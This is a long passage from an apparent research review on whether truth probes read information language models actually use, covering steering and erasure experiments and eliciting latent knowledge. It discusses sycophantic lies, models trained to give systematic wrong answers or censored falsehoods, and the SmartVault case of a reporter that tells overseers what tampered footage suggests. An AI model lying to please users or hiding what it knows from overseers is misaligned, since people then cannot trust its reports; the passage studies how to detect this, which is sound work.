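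## Does changing what the probe reads change the answer?

Better labels and a comparison with the output probabilities help show what a probe reads, but only erasure, swaps and steering can test whether the model uses it. In experiments from 2026, these interventions often changed the answer, but usually only slightly, and they seldom turned a wrong answer into the right one. More often, the model became more confident in an answer it already favoured, or declined to answer.

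### General and specific truth directions

Marks and Tegmark's pushes carried over from statements about cities to statements about Spanish words, while Orgad and colleagues' probes hardly transferred between tasks. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that both results can be right, because activations contain some truth directions that work for many kinds of statement and others that work for only one.

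They used five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and descriptions of right or wrong conduct. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. They also collected what they call sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its first answer for the user's. To get these, they asked the model a science or maths question, then asked it again with a note in which the user claimed relevant expertise and stated a preferred answer. On these lies, probes trained on the five kinds of statement had an AUROC of only about 0.55. A probe trained on all the data did well on every dataset, so a general direction exists even though training on a single kind of statement doesn't find it.

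The 0.55 result may not be a failure. A model that changes its answer after hearing from someone with a PhD in mathematics might be trying to please them, or it might now compute a different answer. In that case, a probe for what the model takes to be true should score the new answer as true. The probe trained on all the data could be detecting deference to the user, whether or not the model lied.

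In another dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie because it goes against what the user expects. A probe that read only literal truth would rank these statements backwards, with an AUROC near 0, while one that read only whether a statement fits the instruction would score near 1. The probes' AUROC was again close to 0.5, which suggests that they read a mixture of the two, or neither.

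For the steering test, Ying and colleagues separated general from specific directions by applying iterative nullspace projection twice, first to all the data together and then to single domains with the general directions removed. They steered Llama-3.1-8B along the resulting directions on 1,024 factual questions. Each question came with its right answer and a wrong one borrowed from another question with the same type of answer, such as a different person's name. They measured how much the push changed

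log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Pushing along the specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and pushing along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. A right answer that was ten times as probable as the wrong one before the push would be about 10.5 times as probable after an average specific push and 9.3 times as probable after the general one.

The pushes had the least effect, almost none, on the tenth of questions where the model leaned furthest towards the wrong answer and a correction would have mattered most. On the tenth where it most strongly favoured the right answer, the specific directions added about 0.10 by making the wrong answer less probable, without changing the probability of the right answer. Ying and colleagues conclude that the specific directions reinforce knowledge the model already acts on.

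The borrowed wrong answers were also easy to reject, since the model preferred the wrong answer on only about a tenth of the questions. A harder test would use wrong answers that the model itself tends to give, as Gekhman and colleagues did.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific directions, and that a probe can find this sum even though the model uses only those specific directions. The result could also come from the sycophantic lies in the data for the general direction. Pushing along the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm on these factual questions, so a general direction built from factual statements alone might not have lowered the difference.

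### Deleting parts of a truth direction

A single probe direction can likewise combine information the model uses with information it ignores. Tiwari and colleagues tried to separate the two in Gemma-2-9B. When the prompt told the model to answer incorrectly, Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

They then used a sparse autoencoder to split each activation into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe's, and again by how much a small change in the feature would change the logit margin between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though this is still well above the 0.61 expected by chance.

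To find out which features affect the answer, Tiwari and colleagues subtracted the features' contributions from the activation and let the model continue. The table shows the percentage of True or False answers that changed, averaged over five runs on 600 statements each. The last row comes from a separate set of runs.

| What they deleted | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|
| 16 random features | 0.8 |
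| 16 features with the largest estimated effect on the margin | 5.4 |
| 16 features best aligned with the probe | 6.1 |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1 |
| 16 features that contribute most to the probe's actual scores | 17.6 |
| The whole probe direction | 18.1 |

Deleting 54 features high on both lists changed 27% of the answers, against about 6% for features high only on the probe's list and 1% for random ones. The contrast was weaker when the features were chosen on one half of the statements and tested on the other, where the figures were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%.

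Deleting the probe's direction changed nearly a fifth of the answers, although the title *Decodability is Not Causality* suggests that the model ignores what the probe reads. Much of the dissociation comes from ranking features by alignment alone, which ignores how active they are. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 adds nothing to the probe's score on a statement where it is inactive, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activity of 10 adds 3. When Tiwari and colleagues accounted for activity, 16 features had almost as much effect as the whole direction.

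Activity doesn't fully explain the results, though. Deleting the features that ranked high only on the probe's list moved the probe's score about five times as much as deleting those that ranked high on both lists (a relative shift of 0.24 against 0.05), but changed fewer answers. So the probe seems to read some information that matters to this answer and some that hardly does.

The changes did not make the model more accurate. In a run on 800 statements, deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 86 answers from True to False and 4 from False to True. Part of this imbalance arises because the model had originally answered True 710 times, but the True answers also changed at a higher rate, 12% compared with 4% of the False answers.

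Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, which implies that about 74 of the 90 changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. At least 70 of the changes from True to False must therefore have been on true statements. We would expect this if the deleted features signal truth, although the model may also have been less sure of those answers. The prompt asked for wrong answers, so deleting the features made the model follow its instructions better.

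### Missed hazards in medical messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to use what a probe reads to correct a model's mistakes in a practical task. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient messages or case descriptions, of which 144 contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model wrote free-text assessments, and they used a list of keywords to determine whether it had raised an alarm. By this measure, it flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%). A linear probe on its activations separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract the 45.1% from the AUROC, expressed as 98.2%, and report a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does.

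The subtraction mixes two measures. The AUROC describes how well the probe ranks hazards above benign cases, while 45.1% is the share of hazards flagged at one threshold. Comparing accuracies is fairer. The probe classified 96.3% of the cases correctly and the model 70.3%, a gap of 26 points.

The keywords also missed some alarms. For example, they included "call your doctor" but did not catch advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A refined list raised the share of hazards counted as flagged from 45.1% to 72.9%. By that list, the model had flagged at least 40 of the 79 hazards it was first counted as missing.

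Another worry is that the probe may detect where a case came from. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases but only 68 of the 256 benign ones, and the rest were real messages from patients' records. A classifier that detected only the source would have an AUROC of

½(1 + 132/144 − 68/256) ≈ 0.83

Basu and colleagues report the model's accuracy separately for each source, but not the probe's. The probe's overall AUROC of 0.982 still limits how much the source can explain. If we treat this cross-validated score as coming from a single probe, it means that the probe wrongly ranks about 660 of the 36,864 possible pairs of a hazard and a benign case. In 11,232 pairs, both cases have the same source. Even if every error fell among those, the probe would still rank 94% of them correctly, so it must also detect something that separates hazards from benign cases within the sources.

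The probe may be detecting little more than vocabulary. It read activations averaged over all the words in the prompt, and its AUROC was already 0.964 at the earliest layer, where the model has done little processing. A classifier that looked for words such as "overdose" might do nearly as well. The activations do contain the information, but the score is weak evidence that the model had worked out that a patient was in danger.

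Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of correcting the misses. One used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 labelled medical concepts, which a user can set by hand. Another raised layer-14 SAE features associated with hazards in Qwen. They also pushed Qwen's activations from the average for hazards it had missed towards the average for hazards it had flagged. They count this as two methods, at layers 22 and 23, but the two are nearly the same.

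| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Flagged hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, hazard features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, push at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen, push at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, push at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
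| Qwen, push at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, random push, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, random push, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The strong pushes in Qwen did better than random ones, although Basu and colleagues didn't test a random push at strength 10. Even the best result left three quarters of the misses uncorrected. They conclude that knowing what a model represents isn't yet enough to reliably correct its errors, which seems right for these methods and this task.

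The results are weaker evidence about whether Qwen uses the information that the probe reads. The probe separates hazards from benign cases, while the push runs from missed hazards to flagged ones, and the cosine between the two directions was only 0.50. The push may simply make the model more likely to raise an alarm, or to phrase its advice in words on the keyword list. Basu and colleagues report the push's effects on hazards but not on benign cases, so false alarms may have risen too.

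Only the experiment with SAE features targeted the hazard information in Qwen directly. Neither that experiment nor its control with random features changed any outcome. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated. But the method also replaced the activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which one would expect to change at least a few borderline outcomes. The lack of any change could mean that the intervention never took effect.

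### Why the most accurate probe may steer badly

When a push along a probe's direction does nothing, the fault may lie in how the researcher trained the probe. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how this happens when a probe predicts a number by least squares. They divide the activations into uncorrelated directions. Along each one, the probe's weight is

w = c / (v + λ/n)

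where c is the covariance between the activations along that direction and the quantity the probe predicts, v is the variance of the activations along it, n is the number of examples, and λ sets the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Without regularisation λ is zero, so a tiny variance can produce a huge weight.

Suppose the model uses a direction with a covariance of 1 and a variance of 4, and ignores another with a covariance of 0.001 and a variance of 0.0001. Without regularisation, the probe gives the used direction a weight of 0.25 and the ignored one a weight of 10, so it points almost entirely along the ignored direction. If λ/n is 1, the weights become 0.2 and about 0.001, and the probe points almost entirely along the used direction.

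Emneby and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B with people's birth years, because earlier work had found a direction for birth year that affects the model's answers. They gave the model prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and swapped the component along the probe's direction between two people. If the model used that direction, it should have predicted the other person's decade. The unregularised probe read birth years most accurately on the data used to fit it, but after the swap the squared error in the predicted decade was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The error was 7.1 with a regularised probe and 6.4 with a direction trained directly to make such swaps work.

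In Llama, an ordinary check on new data would have revealed the problem with the unregularised probe, because its reading error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 on people it hadn't been fitted to. The same check would not have revealed the problem in a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, where the unregularised probe read new examples about ten times as accurately as the regularised one, yet steering with it had virtually no effect.

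Regularising a probe doesn't guarantee that it finds a direction the model uses. Emneby and colleagues chose the regularisation strength that made their interventions work best, and they studied birth year rather than truth. Their proof doesn't cover logistic regression, the usual method for truth probes. But Tiwari and colleagues found a related instability in a logistic truth probe for Gemma. As they varied the regularisation, the probe's training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, while the features with the largest weights changed almost completely. At the strongest setting, its top 30 features had an overlap of 0.07 with those of the unregularised probe, where 1 means identical lists.

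Low-variance directions can also make two probes look more different than they are. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one direction and 0.01 along another, and two probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10). The cosine between the probes is −0.98, so they seem to be near opposites. But almost all the variation in their scores comes from the first direction, where their weights agree, and the correlation between their scores is +0.98. Ying and colleagues compare probes in this second way, by weighting each direction by how much the activations vary along it. For probes w₁ and w₂ and activations with covariance Σ, the measure is

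w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

It accounted for 98% of the variation in how well their probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A near-right angle between two truth probes, such as Poulis and colleagues found, is therefore poor evidence that the probes read different information. The ordinary geometry still matters for steering, because adding (1, 10) to an activation mostly changes the number that hardly ever varies.

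Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested the same trade-off for truth. They built a series of directions by varying λ in

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations for true and false answers, Σ now measures how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that corrects for this variation in order to separate the groups well. As λ grows, the direction turns towards the plain difference of means, which Marks and Tegmark and Li and colleagues had found to steer better than ordinary probes.

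Stronger steering nearly always has a larger effect, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same amount. They studied truthfulness (with TruthfulQA) and sentiment (with Yelp reviews) in three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For both concepts, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But for truthfulness, steering along the best probe's direction changed the margin between the true answer and the best false one only 21% to 64% as much as steering along the difference of means.

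Pushing along the most accurate truth probe's direction affects the answer, but pushing along a less accurate direction affects it more. So if a push along an accurate probe's direction fails to change the answer, that is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

### Whether to answer and what to answer

Several experiments have been more successful at changing whether a model answers than which answer it gives. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studied both in Qwen3-1.7B. Of 784 factual questions, the model answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and declined to answer 147. A probe on the activation just before the first word of the response distinguished refusals from wrong answers with 89.4% accuracy, 7.4 points better than the best classifier that used only the question and its category.

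Kazei pushed this activation once, before the model wrote anything. When the push was about as large as the activation, 97% of the responses that had been wrong began like a refusal, typically with a word such as "As" (from "As of my knowledge cutoff"). But only 30% ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing any activations, led to refusals about as often. The direction therefore seems to control how the response opens.

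Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers. Kazei concludes that suppressing a refusal doesn't bring out hidden knowledge. But wrong answers were likely with these questions. All 147 refusals were about events after the model's presumed training cutoff, so in most cases the model probably had no knowledge to bring out.

Kazei also pushed along a direction from a probe for correct answers and found no comparable control. The few changes were similar in both directions and occurred mostly on the same handful of borderline questions. But that probe was 82.4% accurate, only slightly better than the 80.0% reached by a classifier given the question's text, subject and expected difficulty. If the direction contained little beyond the question's difficulty, there was no reason to expect that pushing along it would correct answers. A test in Llama 3.2 3B would be more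 informative, because correctness probes in that model beat question-based classifiers by 21 to 25 points on two other sets of questions.

Sadeghi and Becker asked their three models 4,000 questions and allowed "I don't know" as a reply. For each model, they examined the 33 to 71 questions where the greedy answer was wrong but at least one of five sampled answers was right. Pushing towards "unknown" corrected 11% of these errors in Llama and 3% in each of the other models, while a random push corrected 6% to 9%. They interpret the corrections as the effect of small pushes on nearly tied answers. However, pushing towards "unknown" is an odd way to look for a missing fact, so its failure is little evidence about what a push towards knowing would do.

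The same push was much better at making the models decline to answer. Where the sampled wrong answers varied, it raised the share of "I don't know" replies by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 for a random push. The increase was only 2 to 5 points where a model kept repeating the same wrong answer, a kind of error that Orgad and colleagues had found hard to detect.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, make the strongest claim that a model acts on its own uncertainty. They gave four models factual questions with four options and recorded each model's confidence, measured as the probability it gave its chosen answer. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second. Its effect was about ten times as large as those of the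 other factors they tested, such as the question's subject and wording.

To test whether confidence causes the difference, they steered Gemma 3 27B. The steering direction was the model's average activation on 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence, minus its average on 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. The steering vectors were small, between 1.5% and 6% of the length of an activation. Steering towards high confidence made the model abstain less, and steering the other way made it abstain more.

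This is good evidence that the activations before an answer affect whether the model gives one. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence, because Kumaran and colleagues selected questions by ranking them on the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining, both measured in the second round. The direction therefore also separates cases where the model was more likely to abstain from cases where it was less likely to, and steering along it would change how often the model abstains even if the model had no separate measure of confidence. The prediction from the first round avoids this problem, since the model couldn't yet abstain, but it is only a correlation.

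Kazei offers a plausible reason why abstention is easier to steer than accuracy. A model can begin a refusal after any question, so one direction can be enough to trigger it. But answering correctly takes a different fact for each question, and no single direction can supply them all.

### When a changed answer misleads

Pushing activations along a direction can change a model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024), Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions can push activations to values that never occur naturally and so activate pathways the network never otherwise uses. Emneby and colleagues cite this warning and reduce the risk by swapping in values from real inputs, but swapping along a single direction doesn't eliminate it.

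A toy model with three numbers shows how this can go wrong. Its activation is (t, 0, t), where t is +1 for true and −1 for false, and its output is the sign of twice the second number plus the third. The first number copies the truth but has no effect on the output. Changing the second number could change the output, but it is zero on every real input, so the third number alone determines the model's answers.

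The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 separates true statements from false ones perfectly because it picks up the first number. If we take a false statement, (−1, 0, −1), and replace its component along this direction with the component from a true statement, we get (0, 1, −1), and the output flips from −1 to +1. But the model always ignores the first number and never uses the second on real inputs. Swapping either number by itself would have left the output unchanged, so testing the parts of a direction separately can expose this problem.

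Kazei's experiments show a related difficulty in a real model. Three directions, from the probe, an SAE feature and direct optimisation, were 50 to 81 degrees apart, but pushing the model along any of them made it open with a refusal. A successful push therefore doesn't show which direction, if any, the model uses when it refuses without being pushed.

### When an unchanged answer misleads

If the answer stays the same, the push may have been too small. At strength 1, Basu and colleagues' push at layer 23 corrected as many answers as it broke, but at strength 10 it corrected 19 and broke 4. A larger intervention doesn't always have a larger effect, though, so testing only the largest one can also underestimate the effect. As Tiwari and colleagues deleted more of the features high on both lists, the share of changed answers rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% at 126 because the later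 deletions moved the margin back the other way.

Counting only changed answers can also miss a real effect. If a model's margin is far above zero, as in Villuri and colleagues' tests where Qwen always answered YES, a push can reduce the margin considerably without changing any answers. Jayabahu's steering test, in which the model almost never switched to telling rivals the truth, could have missed such an effect. Measuring the margin would show whether the push had an effect.

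The choice of activations used to train the probe also matters. Kazei trained refusal probes on the last layer's activations before and after the final normalisation, a step that rescales them. The two probes were almost equally accurate (88.9% and 89.4%). But on new questions, pushing along the direction from before normalisation changed 41% of first words to refusal openings, while pushing along the direction from after it changed 92%. Both pushes acted at the same point in the model, so the difference came only from the training activations.

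Even with a well-trained probe and a push of the right size, an intervention can fail to change the answer if the model stores the information twice and the intervention changes only the copy the model doesn't use. The model with two numbers in the first section is an example. Jayabahu's erasure experiment may have had the same problem, since a new probe could still read the secret bit afterwards.

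A null result is stronger evidence if the same method works on information that the model is known to use. Emneby and colleagues could attribute their null result to their unregularised probe because other directions for birth year did change Llama's answers at the same layer. Kazei's null result for correctness has a weaker check. The same kind of push worked for refusal, but at layer 28, whereas Kazei tested the correctness direction at layer 18.

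## What a probe must do to elicit knowledge that a model does not express

A probe can be useful even if shifting the model's activations along the probe's direction never changes an answer. Detecting when a model is wrong requires less of a probe than finding out what the model has worked out, and making the model answer correctly is a different task again. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is alignment researchers' name for the general problem of getting a reliable report of what a model has worked out, including when its ordinary answers omit it.

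### A reporter that tells people what they would conclude anyway

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary AI system called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond, to explain the problem. The system's predictor takes in camera footage and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The SmartVault chooses plans whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some plans would tamper with the camera, so the footage would look fine even after a thief had taken the diamond. The predictor must take the tampering into account to predict that footage accurately, so in an everyday sense it knows about it.

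Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a second output that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. People can train the reporter only on scenarios where they are sure what happened. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in that training. The direct translator translates what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the predicted footage would believe.

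| Scenario | Where the diamond is | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | in the vault | in the vault | in the vault |
| A thief takes it in full view | gone | gone | gone |
| A thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera, then takes it | gone | gone | in the vault |

The training data can include only scenarios like the top two, because people would label the last one wrongly. If a few such mistakes get into the labels, they favour the human simulator, which reproduces them.

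Christiano and colleagues then looked for penalties that would make training favour the direct translator. One option is to penalise complexity, since the human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while the translator only has to specify where each concept is in the predictor. But if the predictor represents the world as atoms, for example, the translation could be more complicated than the model of a person.

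A linear probe is a reporter with extremely limited complexity. It computes one weighted sum of the model's activations, so it can't simulate a person watching a video. But a language model learns from text that people wrote, so it may already have computed what a person would say, and a linear probe could read that as easily as the truth.

Another option is to penalise a reporter for relying on things the predictor computes late, such as the finished footage. This can fail if a thief tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will notice, because the predictor can then compute what people will believe before it computes whether the theft happens. Christiano and colleagues count any conceivable failure of this kind against a proposal because they want a method that works in the worst case. Their examples don't show how often an ordinary probe would go wrong.

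### Burns's case for searching without labels

In *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns (2022) explains how contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method he developed with colleagues, might help elicit knowledge that a model does not express. A method trained on human labels has to extrapolate to questions that people can't label. CCS uses no labels, so it treats these questions the same way as questions people can label. If it works on questions people can check, that is some evidence that it will also work on questions only a future model can answer.

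The main difficulty, which Burns himself raises, is that CCS might find what a person would say is true instead of the model's own view. He suspects that current models represent little more than the human view, but a more capable model might represent both.

He expects a model to represent only a few such truth-like features consistently, since it is rarely useful to track, for example, whether Bill Gates would agree with a random sentence. CCS could then find these features one at a time, each uncorrelated with those before it. To identify the model's own view, he suggests using questions that no person can answer. The feature for human opinion should give each answer a probability of about 50%, while the feature for the model's view should give probabilities far from 50%.

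This test would work for questions that leave people unsure, but in the SmartVault case people are confident and wrong. Both features would give a confident answer about the faked footage, so confidence couldn't distinguish them. A feature that represents an overconfident group's opinions would also pass the test. Burns also assumes that the model isn't trying to hide what it represents. His essay doesn't claim that CCS can separate a model's beliefs from what a person would say. Farquhar and colleagues later got CCS to find an added word or a character's opinion instead.

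### Models with a known error

Testing any of these ideas requires a model that can work out the right answers but gives wrong ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made such models by fine-tuning (further training) existing ones. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob.

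In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false. In a task about whether two sentences contradict each other, he says they do whenever the second contains a word such as "not" or "never". Mallen and colleagues built 12 tasks like these and fine-tuned eight models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters on each, producing 96 quirky models.

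They trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In a harder version, they trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This imitates the situation ELK is meant for, where people can check easy questions that the model answers truthfully but want to know about hard ones that it may not answer truthfully.

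To score a probe, they compared its AUROC for the truth with a floor and a ceiling:

share of gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers from the last layer in Bob's contexts, which averaged 0.53 on the hard questions. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict correct answers from the last layer in Alice's contexts, which averaged 0.87. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

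| Probing method | Alice to Bob, all questions (%) | Alice's easy to Bob's hard questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81 | 68 |
| Difference of means | 76 | 69 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73 | 60 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89 | 75 |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 85 | 72 |
| CCS | 66 | 54 |
| Principal component of contrast pairs | 66 | 54 |

The right answer was almost as easy to decode when the model was giving Bob's answer as when it was giving Alice's. A probe trained with correct labels in Bob's contexts had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. The remaining gap therefore comes mostly from how the probes transfer, not from information being lost when Bob is in the prompt.

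In Alice's prompts, as in Jayabahu's ally trials, the right answer and the model's answer coincide, so a probe trained on them could learn to follow either one. The result again depended on the layer. When the name changed to Bob, probes in middle layers usually followed the truth, but probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe's lead over guessing was at least 95% of the lead at the best layer. If the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, for example, they would choose the earliest layer with at least 0.88. This rule requires no labels from contexts where the model errs, so people could apply it in practice.

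The results are less favourable to Burns's programme. When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on all the questions, including those that people supposedly can't label, the share recovered on Bob's hard questions fell from 54% to 15%. For the principal component method it fell to 36%. The main attraction of these methods was that they could be trained on such questions. CCS was also sensitive to wording in Mistral 7B, where it recovered 67% with a single prompt format and nothing with a mixture of formats. The methods did have the advantage that they rarely switched to following the model's output.

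Probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts also tended to keep following Bob's rule when Alice was in the prompt. The model therefore seems to represent both answers at once, whichever it gives. Some of Bob's rules are simple properties of the text, such as whether it contains "not", so a probe might decode them from any model. Still, if both signals persist in every context, persistence alone can't make one of them the model's own view.

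### Errors that nobody implanted

A quirky model is a good test of whether a probe follows the truth or the model's output when the two differ, because researchers know the right answer, the wrong rule, and that the model can produce both. They don't know all of this for naturally occurring errors. But the design also makes the right answer easier to probe for, because fine-tuning rewarded the model for computing it whenever Alice appeared, in prompts that differ from Bob's mainly by a name. A model that makes an ordinary mistake may never have computed the right answer.

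Mallen and colleagues also note that their fine-tuned answers didn't have to compete for space with large amounts of other knowledge. They changed the models as little as possible, by adding a small correction to the weights. Retraining all the weights instead lowered the best probe's share of the gap from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. They also note that a model might always use a process that doesn't track truth, but whose answers differ from the truth only on questions people can't check. An Alice context would then give a probe no example of the right process to learn from.

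Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models whose falsehoods come from a developer's normal training. They used two Qwen3 models, whose Chinese developer trained them to censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The researchers asked the models 90 questions on such topics and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts drawn from an uncensored model. The Qwen3 models often made false claims but sometimes answered correctly, which suggests that they have the information.

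Casademunt and colleagues argue that an implanted error may be confined to a small part of a model, which would make it easy to detect. Censorship avoids this problem, but it is still a trained response to recognisable topics, so it is more like Bob's errors than like a wrong guess about an obscure author. The researchers also preferred questions that drew a mixture of true and false answers over those the models always refused, which favours cases where the model has the knowledge.

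An occasional right answer also doesn't show which account the model itself accepts. One of the most effective prompts drops the usual chat format and has the model continue a transcript in which an "Unbiased AI" corrects a censored one. A model could do this well by predicting what a different speaker would write, whichever account it accepts itself. The result may still be good enough for someone who wants the facts about Tiananmen.

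### Flagging false answers

To flag false answers, a probe needs only a signal that separates them from true ones, including in new settings. The model doesn't have to use that signal. For example, a probe that detected only unusual prompts would work only as long as the false answers came from unusual prompts.

Mallen and colleagues built a detector of this kind without showing it any false answers. They ran probes at every layer and collected the scores for each of Alice's easy questions. For a new question, they measured how far its scores x lay from the usual pattern:

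√((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the scores on Alice's easy questions and Σ is their covariance matrix. The distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. But Bob's name is in every prompt that calls for an error, and the detector may be partly responding to the name. The version based on logistic regression still scored 0.78 to 0.85 on the three tasks where the two characters' answers barely differed after fine-tuning.

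A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can also raise many false alarms when false answers are rare. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are false, and a detector flags 90% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and 495 mistaken ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are right. Mallen and colleagues did not set a cut-off score for flagging answers, and say that choosing one may be hard for a detector fitted only to easy questions.

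Evidence is mixed on whether truth probes still track truth on data unlike their training data. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests a larger shift, from comparisons of two numbers to school maths problems with distracting features added. In preliminary tests, adding other simple datasets to the number comparisons made little difference.

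Further training may also change what a probe reads. Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred much better between ordinary statements and sycophantic lies in base models than in chat models. They infer that chat training moves sycophancy into a more separate part of the activations. If so, developers would have to retest a probe after each round of training, using examples where truth doesn't coincide with its usual proxies, as Jayabahu recommends.

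A probe also has to beat simpler methods. Casademunt and colleagues asked the censored models to classify their own answers as true or false, and this worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. People could therefore have found the false answers in this case without looking inside the model. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements had similar accuracy, and their advantage was that they needed less compute.

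### Reporting the model's own estimate

A probe's report needs more support when people can't check the answer, because nobody can measure the probe's accuracy on such questions. Suppose a vault holds a diamond, and a model predicts the camera footage, what a guard watching it will write in the log, and what a scale under the diamond will read. Researchers train two probes on 1,000 scenarios where they know whether the diamond is in the vault, and both probes classify another 1,000 perfectly. The researchers then apply the probes to a plan too complicated for anyone to follow. Probe A gives a 5% chance that the diamond will still be there afterwards, and probe B gives 95%.

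One view is that it doesn't matter whether the model uses what either probe reads. The owner wants to know about the diamond, and an accurate reading is just as valuable if it comes from a copy of the model's estimate that the model doesn't use. Mallen and colleagues similarly argue that a probe no more accurate than people or the model's output can still help if it errs on different questions. The disagreement between A and B is itself a reason to reject the plan.

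The owner has to decide which probe to trust, but the 2,000 checkable scenarios give no reason to prefer either. One reason to prefer a probe is that the model uses the information the probe reads. If the model relies on its estimate of where the diamond is to predict the scale, a wrong estimate leads to wrong predictions, and training will tend to correct it. Training doesn't put this pressure on information that affects no output. Christiano and colleagues include a similar condition in their informal signs that a model knows something: a feature of its computation tracks the fact and improves the model's performance because of that correlation. They don't claim that every case of knowledge must meet this condition.

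It is less clear that a direction with more influence on the output gives a more trustworthy probe. Mallen and colleagues tested influence by reflecting activations to the opposite side of their average along a probe's direction:

h′ = h − 2⟨h − μ, w⟩w

Here h is the activation, μ the average activation and w the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Reflection moves an activation from 3 units above the average along w to 3 units below it. Reflecting along the difference of means affected the model's answers much more than reflecting along the direction from logistic regression. Yet the difference-of-means probe recovered 76% of the gap from Alice to Bob, compared with 81% for logistic regression, and the two performed about equally well on hard questions.

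Showing that the model uses the signal a probe reads doesn't identify the right probe in the vault example either. Probe B may read what the guard will conclude, which the model needs to predict the log. Both probes' signals would then affect the output, but they would differ in which predictions they affect.

A swap experiment could test this on scenarios that people understand. Researchers would run the model once with the diamond safe and once with a thief taking it in full view, then copy only the component along A's direction from the theft run into the safe run. If A reads the model's estimate of where the diamond is, the predicted scale reading should fall to zero. If B reads the guard's conclusion, swapping along B should change the log entry but not the scale reading. These results would be a good reason to trust A's output on the complicated plan.

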